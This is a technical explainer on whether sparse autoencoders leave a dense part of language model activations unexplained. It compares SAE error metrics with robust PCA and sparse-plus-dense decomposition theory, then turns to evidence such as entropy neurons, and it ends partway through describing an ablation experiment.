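# Do sparse autoencoders leave a dense part of language model activations unexplained? What sparse-plus-dense decomposition can show

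## Sparse autoencoders, their error, and three things called "dense"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a language model to break them into parts a person can interpret. It approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The sum never matches the state exactly, and researchers disagree about what the remainder contains.

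One proposal is that language models hold some information in a dense component, which is present on all or nearly all text and can't be expressed as a sum of a few directions. A statistical method called robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) looks suited to such data because it splits a table of numbers into a sparse part and a low-rank part, meaning a part that varies along only a few directions. The low-rank part might be what the SAE misses, but that depends on what "dense" means, and the literature uses the word for at least three different things.

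### What an SAE takes apart

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, this vector has 2,304 entries. Most of the work on SAE error concerns the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to ("residual" here doesn't mean error). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released more than 400 open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones.

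Reading the entries one at a time reveals little, because single neurons in a language model tend to encode many concepts at once, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. A common hypothesis is that superposition causes this. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes superposition as a model encoding more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles to each other. A feature here is a property the model itself represents.

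Directions that overlap interfere, and the scheme works only if the model uses each feature rarely. For example, three features might lie in a plane, with A along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (−0.6, −0.8). If only C is present, at strength 5, the activation is (−3, −4). Projecting that onto the three directions gives −3 for A, −4 for B and 5 for C, so discarding the negative readings recovers C perfectly. If A and C are both present at strength 5, the activation is (2, −4), and the readings for A and C are both 2 instead of 5. Such interference is uncommon when each feature appears on one token in a thousand. A feature present on every token would interfere with every feature that overlaps it whenever that feature appeared, which is why a dense component would be hard to fit into this scheme.

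### The equations

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here x is the activation, E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. The vector f has far more entries than x, from 16,384 to about a million in Gemma Scope. Each entry is a latent, which "fires" on a token when it is nonzero. The columns of D, each scaled to length one, form the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues call the SAE's learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the model's features, since a latent may not correspond to a feature.

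Training minimises the squared error plus a sparsity term:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

Without some pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with 4,608 latents could copy every Gemma 2 2B activation exactly, using two opposite directions for each coordinate, and reveal nothing. Peng and colleagues justify this pressure on the grounds that a whole dataset spans many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few.

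Early SAEs use a ReLU for σ, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty for S, which is the sum of the latents' values. This penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every latent that fires, so there is error even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose one latent has exactly the right direction and its true strength is a. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2.

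Two later designs avoid this by separating the choice of latents from the estimate of their size. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and leaves the rest unchanged. S then counts the latents that fire, which can vary from token to token, unlike in a TopK SAE. A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Lieberum and colleagues train the thresholds with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate gradient.

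### Measuring the error

The reconstruction error is the vector x − x̂. L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of always predicting the average activation. Explained variance is one minus the FVU.

In this worked example, the dictionary is the three directions A, B and C. The encoder projects onto each direction with no offsets, and every latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 2.5.

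| Token | Activation | Latents that fire | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | A = 3 | (3, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | B = 4 | (0, 4) | 0 |
| 3 | (−3, −4) | C = 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −2) | none | (0, 0) | 4 |

Three firings over four tokens give an L0 of 0.75. The average activation is (0, 0), so guessing it every time produces squared errors of 13, 16, 25 and 4, or 58 in total. The SAE's total is 8, so the FVU is 8/58, about 14%.

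Lowering the thresholds to 1 makes more latents fire. Token 1 now uses both A and B and is reconstructed exactly. On token 4, C fires at 1.6 and the squared error drops to 1.44. L0 rises to 1.25 and the FVU falls to 2.5%. Lowering the thresholds further doesn't improve token 4, even though the dictionary can represent it exactly, as 2.5 of C plus 1.5 of A equals (0, −2). The encoder can't produce this combination because it is a single matrix multiplication, which gives 0 for A on that token. Deleting B from the dictionary would leave token 2 unexplained because a direction would be missing. A tight sparsity budget, a weak encoder and an incomplete dictionary all leave error, even when the activations contain nothing dense.

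### How much current SAEs leave

Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAEs, lists one with 16,384 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*). About 80 latents fire on the average token. The explained variance is 0.75, so the SAE leaves a quarter of the variance in the activations unexplained.

That figure shifts with the yardstick. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without subtracting the average first. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the length of the error over the length of the activation, with no squaring. Neuronpedia also lists a mean squared error of 1.54 and an average activation length of 149. If the 1.54 is an average over the 2,304 coordinates, the same SAE leaves about 16% of the squared length, or an unsquared ratio of about 0.4.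 So 25%, 16% and 40% can all describe one SAE, and comparisons across papers need care. (The gap between 25% and 16% is what one would expect if the activations share a large average, which adds to their length and not to their variance.)

Letting more latents fire (a higher L0) reliably reduces the error. Zaher and colleagues measured 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, the error peaks in the middle layers, dips, and rises sharply at the end. Raising L0 lowered the error throughout without changing this pattern. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor suite for the Gemma 3 models, that higher L0 and wider dictionaries perform better. The unexplained part is somewhat smaller elsewhere. On the small open model Pythia-1.4B, *ReSAE* (2026) reports explained variance between 0.780 and 0.864 for an SAE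 variant that removes a linearly predictable component before training, and higher values for ordinary SAEs.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (May 2026) trained TopK SAEs on one vector per image caption, made by averaging the middle-layer activations over the caption's tokens and scaling the result to length one. For Gemma 3 4B on captions from the COCO image collection, with 16,384 latents, the "residual" is 0.266 at k = 32, 0.230 at k = 64 and 0.203 at k = 128. Doubling the dictionary from 8,192 latents at k = 64 reduced the residual from 0.242 to 0.230, a smaller drop than doubling k produced. The paper does not specify whether the residual is a length or a squared length. If it is a length, the squared shares are about 7%, 5% and 4%. Averaging also largely removes what is specific to single tokens. These results are good evidence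 that error falls slowly as k grows, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how much variance a per-token SAE leaves unexplained.

Would a large enough dictionary close the gap? Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a law to SAEs trained on one layer of a GPT-4-series model, which Zaher and colleagues restate as follows, with M the number of latents and k the number that fire:

error = A(k) · M^(−α(k)) + B(k)

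The power-law term shrinks as the dictionary grows. With α = 0.181, the value for GPT-4 at k = 50, each doubling of M removes about 12% of it. The other term, B(k), is a floor, the error that remains at that sparsity however large the dictionary is. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) starts from this floor and from Gao and colleagues' guess that activations may contain components with denser structure than SAE features, such as Gaussian noise. The floor is an extrapolation, however, and Zaher and colleagues could fit one at only six of the 68 layers because the others lack SAEs at enough different widths.

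### Dense latents, dense subspaces, dense remainders

A dense latent is a latent that fires on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%. Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), found one in GPT-2 small that fires about 40% of the time and grows stronger later in the text. Dense latents are part of the reconstruction, so what they account for is, by definition, not in the error.

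A dense low-rank subspace is a small set of directions along which nearly every token has a substantial component. It is a property of the activations and does not depend on any SAE. An SAE may reconstruct it well, badly or wastefully.

A dense remainder is a part of the activations that neither a few dictionary directions nor a small subspace can capture. The standard example is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, any 20 directions fixed in advance would capture less than 1% of that noise. If a dense remainder exists, much of it should end up in the reconstruction error, but the error can also contain much else.

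An SAE can have dense latents and represent a dense subspace without leaving any error. Suppose every activation contains a quantity p along a fixed direction u, positive on half the tokens and negative on the others. The SAE can represent this dense one-dimensional subspace with one latent for u and one for −u. Each latent fires on half the tokens, so both are dense, and together they reproduce p exactly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this arrangement as the optimal code for a dense variable when latents cannot be negative. In the same derivation, a single latent is enough when the variable is sparse.

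Coding a subspace this way reduces sparsity. A 20-dimensional subspace takes up about 20 latents on every token. An SAE with an L0 of 80 still has about 60 for everything else, but one limited to 32 has only about 12. Training may well leave part of the subspace uncoded in the smaller budget, and that part then appears in the error.

A dense subspace can also exist without dense latents. Suppose every activation has a component in a certain plane, pointing anywhere around the circle, and the SAE places 100 latents at equal angles. Each token uses the nearest latent, so each latent fires on about 1% of tokens, and the squared error is at most 0.1% of the component's squared length. The plane can't be detected from the firing rates. In practice, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens by using an aggressive penalty on frequent firing. The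 penalty changes the SAE but not the model's activations, so the absence of dense latents in such an SAE is not evidence that the model lacks dense structure.

An SAE can leave error even when activations have no dense structure. Suppose activations are made up of 1,000 equally strong features at right angles to each other, each present on 1% of tokens, and an SAE has learned 900 of them perfectly. The FVU is then 10%, though no latent is dense and no small subspace stands out from the rest.

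Two bodies of work use "dense" in nearly opposite senses. In robust PCA, the part that is not sparse is low-rank, so a small subspace holds all of it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark write activations as a sparse sum plus a term called Dense(x), which they define as the part that no low-dimensional subspace holds. The Gaussian noise that Gao and colleagues had in mind fits this second definition and could not be low-rank. Searching a model's activations for a low-rank component would therefore not test their guess.

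The shortfall has three main possible explanations. It may be real dense structure, of either kind, that a sparse code cannot express with the few features it is allowed to use. It may be an artefact of fitting, caused by penalties, thresholds and encoders that leave error even where the model's own features are sparse. Or it may consist of features that the dictionary has not yet learned, or features that lie along curves, which a few straight directions can only approximate.

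## What robust PCA separates, and when the answer is unique

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a table of data by the few directions along which it varies most. It copes well with small noise in every entry, but one badly corrupted entry can push its answer arbitrarily far from the truth. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, studied errors of the opposite kind, which can be any size but affect only some of the entries. They write the data matrix as

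M = L + S

where L has low rank and S is mostly zeros. The rank of L and the positions of the nonzero entries in S are both unknown.

Either L or S can be the part of interest. In surveillance video, with one frame per column, L is the still background and S is whatever moves. The paper's example closest to language is a table of how often each word appears in each document. L could capture the common words that every document uses, and S the few key words that set each document apart. The idea that activations contain a dense component is roughly the same, with tokens in place of documents and features in place of words.

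### Principal Component Pursuit

Endless pairs of matrices add up to M, including M itself plus zero. Candès and colleagues choose the pair that minimises

‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

and call this Principal Component Pursuit. The first term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of L. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix varies along each of its separate directions, and the rank is the number that are not zero. The second term, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S. Minimising the rank and the number of nonzero entries directly is intractable in general. The two norms are convex stand-ins for them, so standard algorithms can find the minimum.

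A 100 × 100 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has one nonzero singular value, equal to 1. With λ = 0.1, it adds 1 to the objective as part of L and 0.1 as part of S, so robust PCA puts it in S. A 100 × 100 matrix of all ones also has rank one, but its nonzero singular value is 100. It adds 100 to the objective as part of L and 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 as part of S, so robust PCA puts it in L.

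### When the split is unique

The single 1 in that example went to S only because of the penalty. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is that 1 is both sparse and low-rank, so the 1 could belong to either S or L. Requiring that L not be sparse rules out such cases.

Recovery can also fail when the nonzero entries of S are concentrated in one column. Suppose the first column of S is the negative of the first column of L, and the rest of S is zero. Then M is L with its first column set to zero. Its rank is no higher than L's, so it is sensible to read M as entirely low-rank, and no method could recover the original L and S.

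Candès and colleagues exclude the first case with a condition called incoherence. Write L = UΣVᵀ, where U and V each hold r perpendicular unit vectors (the singular vectors) and r is the rank. For an n × n matrix, the condition with parameter μ is

‖Uᵀeᵢ‖² ≤ μr/n and ‖Vᵀeᵢ‖² ≤ μr/n for every coordinate i,

and no entry of UVᵀ exceeds √(μr)/n in size.

Here eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The singular vectors spread evenly over all the coordinates when μ is near 1, and some of them concentrate on a few coordinates when μ is large. The assumption that the nonzero entries of S fall at random, with every set of m positions equally likely, excludes the second case.

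Under these assumptions, Principal Component Pursuit with λ = 1/√n recovers L and S exactly, with probability at least 1 − c/n¹⁰, provided that

rank(L) ≤ ρᵣ n / (μ (log n)²) and m ≤ ρₛ n²

where c, ρᵣ and ρₛ are fixed constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. The nonzero entries of S can be as large as one likes and can make up a constant fraction of the matrix. For a rectangular matrix, λ is one over the square root of the longer side, and the rank limit uses the shorter side divided by the squared logarithm of the longer one. With 2,304 coordinates (the width of Gemma 2 2B) and 10,000 tokens, that ratio is about 27, so even before the unknown constant the theorem is about ranks of a few dozen.

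Random positions are a strong assumption for real data. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, give a condition for exact recovery that doesn't require it. They define one quantity that is small when matrices sharing L's row or column space can't be sparse, and another that is small when matrices with S's pattern of nonzeros can't have a large singular value. If the product of the two is below 1/6, recovery is exact for a range of penalties. They also prove that the product is at least 1 when both quantities are computed for the same nonzero matrix, so no matrix can meet the condition as both the low-rank part and the sparse part.

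In exchange, the limit on S is much tighter. In a corollary that Candès and colleagues quote, the number of nonzeros in any column, times √(μr/n), must stay below 1/12. For a perfectly spread L with n = 2,304, that allows three nonzeros per column at rank one and none at rank 20. *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2010) loosened this limit considerably. Its condition lets a constant fraction of the entries be nonzero without assuming random positions, as long as no row or column holds too many. The number it permits is still smaller than in the random case, by roughly a factor of the rank.

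All of these results suppose that M is exactly a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, add a third term:

M = L + S + Z

Z can be nonzero in every entry and need not be low-rank, so it is the natural term for a dense remainder such as Gaussian noise. The program minimises the same objective but lets L + S differ from M by up to δ, an upper limit on the size of Z (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Under the same conditions as before, the combined error in L and S is at most about 18nδ.

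That bound is of little use if Z is large. With n = 2,304, it is about 41,000 times δ. The Gemma Scope SAE described earlier leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. If all of that were dense noise, δ would be half the size of the centred data, and the bound would exclude nothing. The bound covers the worst case, and in the paper's simulations the program recovered L accurately under broad conditions. But the method takes the size of Z as an input, so it can't be used to measure how much dense remainder there is.

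A successful run of Principal Component Pursuit does not show that the data have the assumed structure, because the method returns an L and an S for any matrix. Szolnoky (2026), in *D-SLR*, distinguishes methods that recover components assumed to exist from methods that only approximate the given matrix well, and notes that the guarantees for the first kind depend on a model of the data. His own method is of the second kind. On the embedding tables of language models (which hold one vector per token in the vocabulary), it kept half the parameters and changed about a tenth as many of the model's predictions as ordinary low-rank compression did. This result is a good reason to use a sparse-plus-low-rank format for compression, but it is not evidence that the tables were built from sparse and low-rank components.

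### Sparse in which coordinates?

To apply robust PCA to activations, we would stack them as the columns of M, with one column per token and one row for each of the 2,304 coordinates. The resulting S is sparse in those raw coordinates, but SAE features aren't. In the earlier three-direction example, a token containing only feature C used one of the three features but both coordinates.

In 2,304 dimensions, a feature along a typical direction makes nearly every entry nonzero in the columns where it appears and adds nothing to the others. Its nonzero entries therefore fill whole columns, a pattern that the random-position assumption rules out. The low-rank part L would not capture the features either, because a sum of thousands of them, each active on its own small set of tokens, can have full rank. Activations made entirely of sparse features could therefore be neither sparse nor low-rank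 in the sense robust PCA requires.

S would isolate large values in single coordinates. If one coordinate were large on nearly every token, the separation would be ambiguous, because a matrix with one nonzero row is both sparse and rank one. Outlier Pursuit, a variant that Szolnoky includes in his comparison, applies sparsity to whole data points instead of single entries. On activations, it would separate unusual tokens from ordinary ones, but it wouldn't identify which features each token contains either.

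Researchers already split language models' weight matrices into sparse and low-rank parts. *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2025) cites this as a way to compress or fine-tune them. Weight matrices hold the model's learned parameters, so those results don't directly show what activations contain.

### A low-rank part plus a known dictionary

A closer model replaces S with a matrix that is sparse in a dictionary:

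Y = X + RA

Y holds the activations, and X is the low-rank part. The columns of R are the dictionary directions, and each column of A holds their coefficients on one token. In SAE terms, R is the decoder matrix and A holds the latents. Robust PCA is the special case in which R is the identity matrix.

Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, introduced this model to find anomalies in network traffic. They assume that R is known and minimise

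‖X‖* + λ‖A‖₁ subject to Y = X + RA

If R had no more columns than rows, multiplying by its pseudo-inverse would seem to turn this back into robust PCA. SAE dictionaries are much wider than that, and different sets of coefficients can produce the same activation, so no such inverse exists. (Even with a narrow dictionary the trick can fail. Rambhatla, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dictionary-Based Generalization of Robust PCA with Applications to Target Localization*, point out that if the dictionary has fewer columns than the rank of X, the transformed X may no longer be low-rank relative to its new size.)

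The split can fail to be unique in two ways that mirror those of robust PCA. First, RA may itself be low-rank. A latent that fires on every token contributes a rank-one matrix to RA, as does a group of latents that always fire together in fixed proportions. Second, X may be sparse in R, because a few dictionary directions span its column space. The earlier example of a dense quantity along a direction u, with latents for u and −u, is an example of both.

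The wide dictionary adds a further problem. If a sparse combination of its columns sums to zero, adding that combination's coefficients to A leaves Y unchanged. This happens when a dictionary contains both u and −u, since equal amounts of the two cancel.

Mardani and colleagues prove exactly when these problems are absent, in the simplified case where one already knows which entries of A are nonzero and which row and column spaces X has. The split is then unique if and only if no nonzero matrix fits both descriptions, and R sends no nonzero matrix with A's pattern to zero. Without that knowledge, recovery needs stronger conditions. Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *A Dictionary Based Generalization of Robust PCA*, state theirs in terms of four measures, with X = UΣVᵀ as before:

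| Measure | What it compares | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The matrices that RA could be, given which latents fire where, with those sharing X's row or column space | The two parts nearly overlap |
| γ_UR | Each dictionary direction with the subspace that X occupies | Some dictionary direction lies in that subspace |
| γ_V | The row space of X with single tokens | X depends heavily on a few tokens |
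| ξ | The largest entry of RᵀUVᵀ | A dictionary direction lines up with the singular vectors of X, especially if few tokens carry them |

(This μ is the cosine of the smallest angle between two spaces of matrices, not the μ of Candès and colleagues.) If all four are small enough, and λ lies in a range that depends on them, minimising the objective recovers X and A exactly.

The theorem also requires the number of nonzero entries in A to be at most (1 − μ)²/2 times the number of tokens, divided by the rank of X. Even if the two parts are perpendicular and X has rank one, the average L0 can be at most one half. With a rank of 20, the limit falls to one firing per 40 tokens, which an SAE with an L0 of 80 exceeds by a factor of 3,200.

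The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Rambhatla and colleagues report that the method works beyond it in practice. But their simulations used 100 × 100 matrices with at most one nonzero coefficient per column on average, so they don't show how the method would perform with 80 latents per token and a dictionary of 16,384.

The earlier analysis by Mardani and colleagues also assumed that each row of A has few nonzero entries. Each row holds one latent's activations across all tokens, so this assumption rules out dense latents. Rambhatla and colleagues removed this assumption, but their analysis allows so few firings in total that the change makes little difference for an SAE.

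### The penalty sets what counts as dense

A small example shows what the program does when a direction could go in either part. Suppose the activations of N tokens have a component along a unit direction u, with coefficient +1 or −1 on a fraction p of the tokens and zero on the rest. The dictionary contains u, and its other directions are perpendicular to u, so they can't help represent this component.

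Placed in X, the component is a rank-one matrix. Its single singular value is the length of its list of coefficients, so it costs √(pN). Placed in RA, it needs one coefficient of size 1 on each of pN tokens, so it costs λpN. The low-rank part is cheaper when

√(pN) < λpN, which means p > 1/(λ²N)

With N = 10,000 and λ = 0.03, the cut-off is 1/9, or about 11% of tokens.

| Share of tokens | Cost in the low-rank part | Cost in the sparse part | Cheaper |
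|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3 | Sparse |
| 5% | 22.4 | 15 | Sparse |
| 11.1% | 33.3 | 33.3 | Equal |
| 20% | 44.7 | 60 | Low-rank |
| 100% | 100 | 300 | Low-rank |

A direction in the dictionary explains the activations equally well in either part, so only the penalty determines where it goes. At λ = 0.1, the cut-off is 1% of tokens. At λ = 0.01, the value that Candès and colleagues' formula gives for a matrix whose longer side is 10,000, the cut-off is 100%, so a direction in the dictionary never has a lower penalty in the low-rank part. Setting λ to about 0.032 would reproduce the usual 10% convention for dense latents, but only because λ was chosen to match it.

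The cut-off also depends on the sample size. With λ fixed at 0.03, collecting 100,000 tokens from the same model instead of 10,000 lowers the cut-off from 11% to 1.1%. Setting λ to 3/√N would keep it at 11%. The component's strength does not affect the cut-off, because doubling every coefficient doubles both penalties.

The theorem of Rambhatla and colleagues does not cover this example. It requires γ_UR to be below one half, but here γ_UR is 1 because the dictionary contains a direction that lies exactly in the subspace of X. This is expected, since there is no unique answer to recover. The theorem's lower limit on λ still leads to the same boundary. It requires λ ≥ ξ, and here ξ = 1/√(pN), so p ≥ 1/(λ²N).

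If the coefficients vary in size, the program can split one direction between the low-rank and sparse parts. Suppose the coefficient is 1 on 9,900 tokens and 10 on the other 100, with λ = 0.03 again. The objective is about 141 if everything goes in the low-rank part and 327 if everything goes in the sparse part. Its minimum is about 125, where the low-rank part contains each token's coefficient up to 3.1 and the sparse part contains the remaining 6.9 on the 100 strong tokens. Someone reading the output could easily mistake this for a dense background plus a separate rare feature.

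The program improves on firing rates in one respect, because it can detect a dense plane that is split among many rarely firing latents. Take the earlier dense plane, which 100 such latents covered between them. If the component in that plane has length 1 on all 10,000 tokens, putting it in the low-rank part adds about 141 to the objective, because it has two singular values of about 71. Putting it in the sparse part adds about 300 at λ = 0.03, since each token still needs coefficients adding up to roughly 1. The whole plane therefore goes to the low-rank part, even though no latent is dense. The ℓ1 penalty adds up coefficients across the dictionary, so splitting the plane among many latents doesn't reduce the penalty.

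### Fixing the dense subspace in advance

Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, take a different route, which handles one data vector at a time:

y = Ax + Bu

Both A and B are given. The columns of A now span the dense subspace, and x holds the coefficients along them, which need not be sparse. B is the dictionary, and u, which was a direction in the last example, is now a sparse vector of coefficients. There is no rank to minimise because the choice of A already fixes the dense subspace and its dimension.

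Uniqueness depends on the smallest angle between the subspace spanned by A and the subspace spanned by the dictionary directions in use. If this angle is greater than zero, no nonzero vector lies in both subspaces. If the directions in use are also linearly independent, y has only one decomposition, apart from changes to x that leave Ax the same. If the s directions in use are unknown, the angle must be positive between the span of A and the span of the true set combined with any other set of s directions, and any 2s columns of B must be linearly independent.

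This condition is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. A 20-dimensional dense subspace and two sets of 80 dictionary directions need 180 independent directions, and Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. If the directions were random, overlap would be very unlikely. The condition fails when a dictionary direction lies inside the dense subspace, or when a few dictionary directions combine to give one that does. An SAE with dense latents may well include such directions.

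A positive angle makes the split unique on perfect data, but if the angle is too small, slight errors in the data can change the split greatly. Let A point along (1, 0) and let B have one direction 5 degrees away from it, about (0.996, 0.087). A contributes nothing to the second coordinate, so the sparse coefficient is that coordinate divided by 0.087. An error of 0.1 in the second coordinate therefore changes the coefficient by about 1.15.

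Tasissa and colleagues find the split by minimising ‖Ax‖² + ‖u‖₁ subject to y = Ax + Bu. They prove that with enough measurements this recovers both parts with high probability, if A and B overlap little. The permitted overlap shrinks as x grows, so the guarantee is more restrictive when the dense part is larger. In simulations, recovery also became harder as they added columns to A.

They then built a dense and sparse autoencoder, DenSaE, which learns A and B from data and is a forerunner of SAEs with a dense branch. It penalises the squared length of Ax and the ℓ1 norm of u, and its encoder computes each code through repeated small corrections. On images of handwritten digits, the reconstruction loss was 6.83, 6.30 and 3.04 when A had 5, 25 and 200 of the 400 filters (dictionary directions), respectively. When A had 25 filters, these were 6% of the dictionary but 28% of the 50 filters most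 important for reconstruction. When they trained a classifier on the finished codes, none of the filters most important for recognising the digit was dense.

On natural images, Ax captured smooth areas and Bu captured edges. That division makes sense for photographs, but the model was built to separate a smooth part from a sparse part, and the researchers chose the number of filters in A. The comparison with networks that have no A is more informative. At four levels of added noise, DenSaE removed noise better than a sparse network whose filters shared one fixed bias. A sparse network that learned a separate bias for each filter did better than DenSaE at the two lower noise levels and practically matched it at the two higher ones.

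The filters of that last network had split on their own into a large group that was rarely active and a small group that had low biases and was densely active. Tasissa and colleagues conclude that such a network implicitly learns the dense-plus-sparse model. SAEs also learn a bias for each latent, so dense latents could arise in the same way.

### When the dictionary is learned as well

An SAE learns its dictionary from the same activations it decomposes, so none of these guarantees applies to it as stated. Every uniqueness condition above depends on whether the low-rank part resembles the dictionary, and training can change that by adding a dense direction to the dictionary or leaving it out. In the example with the 11% cut-off, there was a choice between the two parts only because u was in the dictionary.

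Most theory on learned dictionaries leaves out the low-rank part. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, older results on when a dictionary is recoverable assume that sparse codes generated the data, which is in dispute here. The paper drops this assumption and derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have, whatever the data. It covers only the dictionary, not the effects of the SAE's architecture.

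The most relevant recent result is in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, where Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Such agreement is a weaker requirement than finding the model's true features, but if two runs disagree, at least one of them hasn't found those features.

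Their first theorem shows that, for some dictionaries, given any encoder, another encoder reconstructs the data just as accurately with different latents firing. Even a perfectly stable dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee stable codes.

Their positive theorem says that the dictionary and codes are both nearly unique if the reconstruction error is small and three further conditions hold. For any two tokens, all the latents that fire on either one must have directions nearly perpendicular to one another. The combinations of latents that fire must be varied enough, and so must the values of those latents. The possible disagreement between two runs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

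The experiments used SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40, trained on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Matched latents from two standard TopK SAEs had directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.81. The sets of latents firing on a token overlapped by only 40%, measured as the number that fired in both SAEs divided by the number that fired in either. Allowing latents to take negative values raised the similarity to 0.87 and the overlap to 63%.

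Nelson and colleagues got their lowest error from a design that combined a more powerful, multi-step encoder with negative values and a penalty that pushes co-occurring directions apart. Its error was 0.148, against 0.166 for the standard SAE, but its overlap was slightly worse, at 38%. On synthetic data made from random directions with exactly sparse codes, the same design reached an error of 0.001 and an overlap of 99.7%. Nelson and colleagues attribute the gap between the two results to optimisation difficulties. The gap could also arise because language model activations aren't exactly sparse in any dictionary of that size, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

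The theorem can't settle it either, because its assumptions exclude the simplest dense component. It requires varied combinations of latents, so some pairs of tokens must have no latents in common, which is impossible if one latent fires on every token. Splitting that latent into one for u and one for −u avoids this but breaks the requirement that directions be nearly perpendicular, because a pair of tokens can then use both. The theorem also has no low-rank term alongside the dictionary that could represent the component instead. Its guarantee is tight only when the reconstruction error is close to zero, whereas the dispute about dense structure concerns an error that can reach a quarter of the variance.

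## The case that activations contain dense structure

Some information is relevant to nearly every prediction a language model makes. To predict a full stop, for example, a model needs to represent roughly how far into the sentence it is. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model might store such information along a consistent direction in every activation, and that an SAE then learns this direction as a dense latent. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues) hypothesises that activations contain a low-rank, dense component that is important to the model's computation but inherently unsuited to sparse coding, and tests this with an SAE that has a dense branch.

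A model could avoid the interference that comes with superposition by storing such information separately. If each had its own dimension, 50 such quantities would take up about 2% of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, leaving the rest for sparse features.

But information can matter on every token without being represented densely. A model could represent position in a sentence as a graded quantity along one direction, or as a set of features such as "first few words" and "around the tenth word", each present on a small share of tokens. Both would work equally well for predicting the full stop, so only experiments can show which one a model uses.

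### How a model can store its confidence

The best-understood example is the model's confidence in its next prediction. At the end of a language model, a normalisation step divides the activation by a measure of its size. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's final activation have hardly any effect on the scores. The unembedding matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 scores, but its singular values drop almost to zero at about the 755th. A few neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively to those dozen directions.

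These neurons act through the normalisation. Suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has length 3, the activation has no component in the ignored directions, and two candidate tokens have scores 3 apart. The model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%. Then add a component of length 4 in the ignored directions. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so the normalisation shrinks everything to 3/5 of its previous size. The scores are now 1.8 apart, and the probabilities are 86% and 14%. The same token is still more likely, but the model is less confident.

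To check this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the test with the normalisation factor held constant. Holding the factor constant made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it, but hardly changed the effect for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

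This is good evidence that the activations have a low-rank part that affects every prediction, and the evidence doesn't depend on an SAE. However, it concerns only a few directions at the very end of the model, while much of the dispute is about the middle layers.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Researchers had often treated dense latents as a flaw in SAE training. Sun and colleagues tested this view on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then set every activation's component in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

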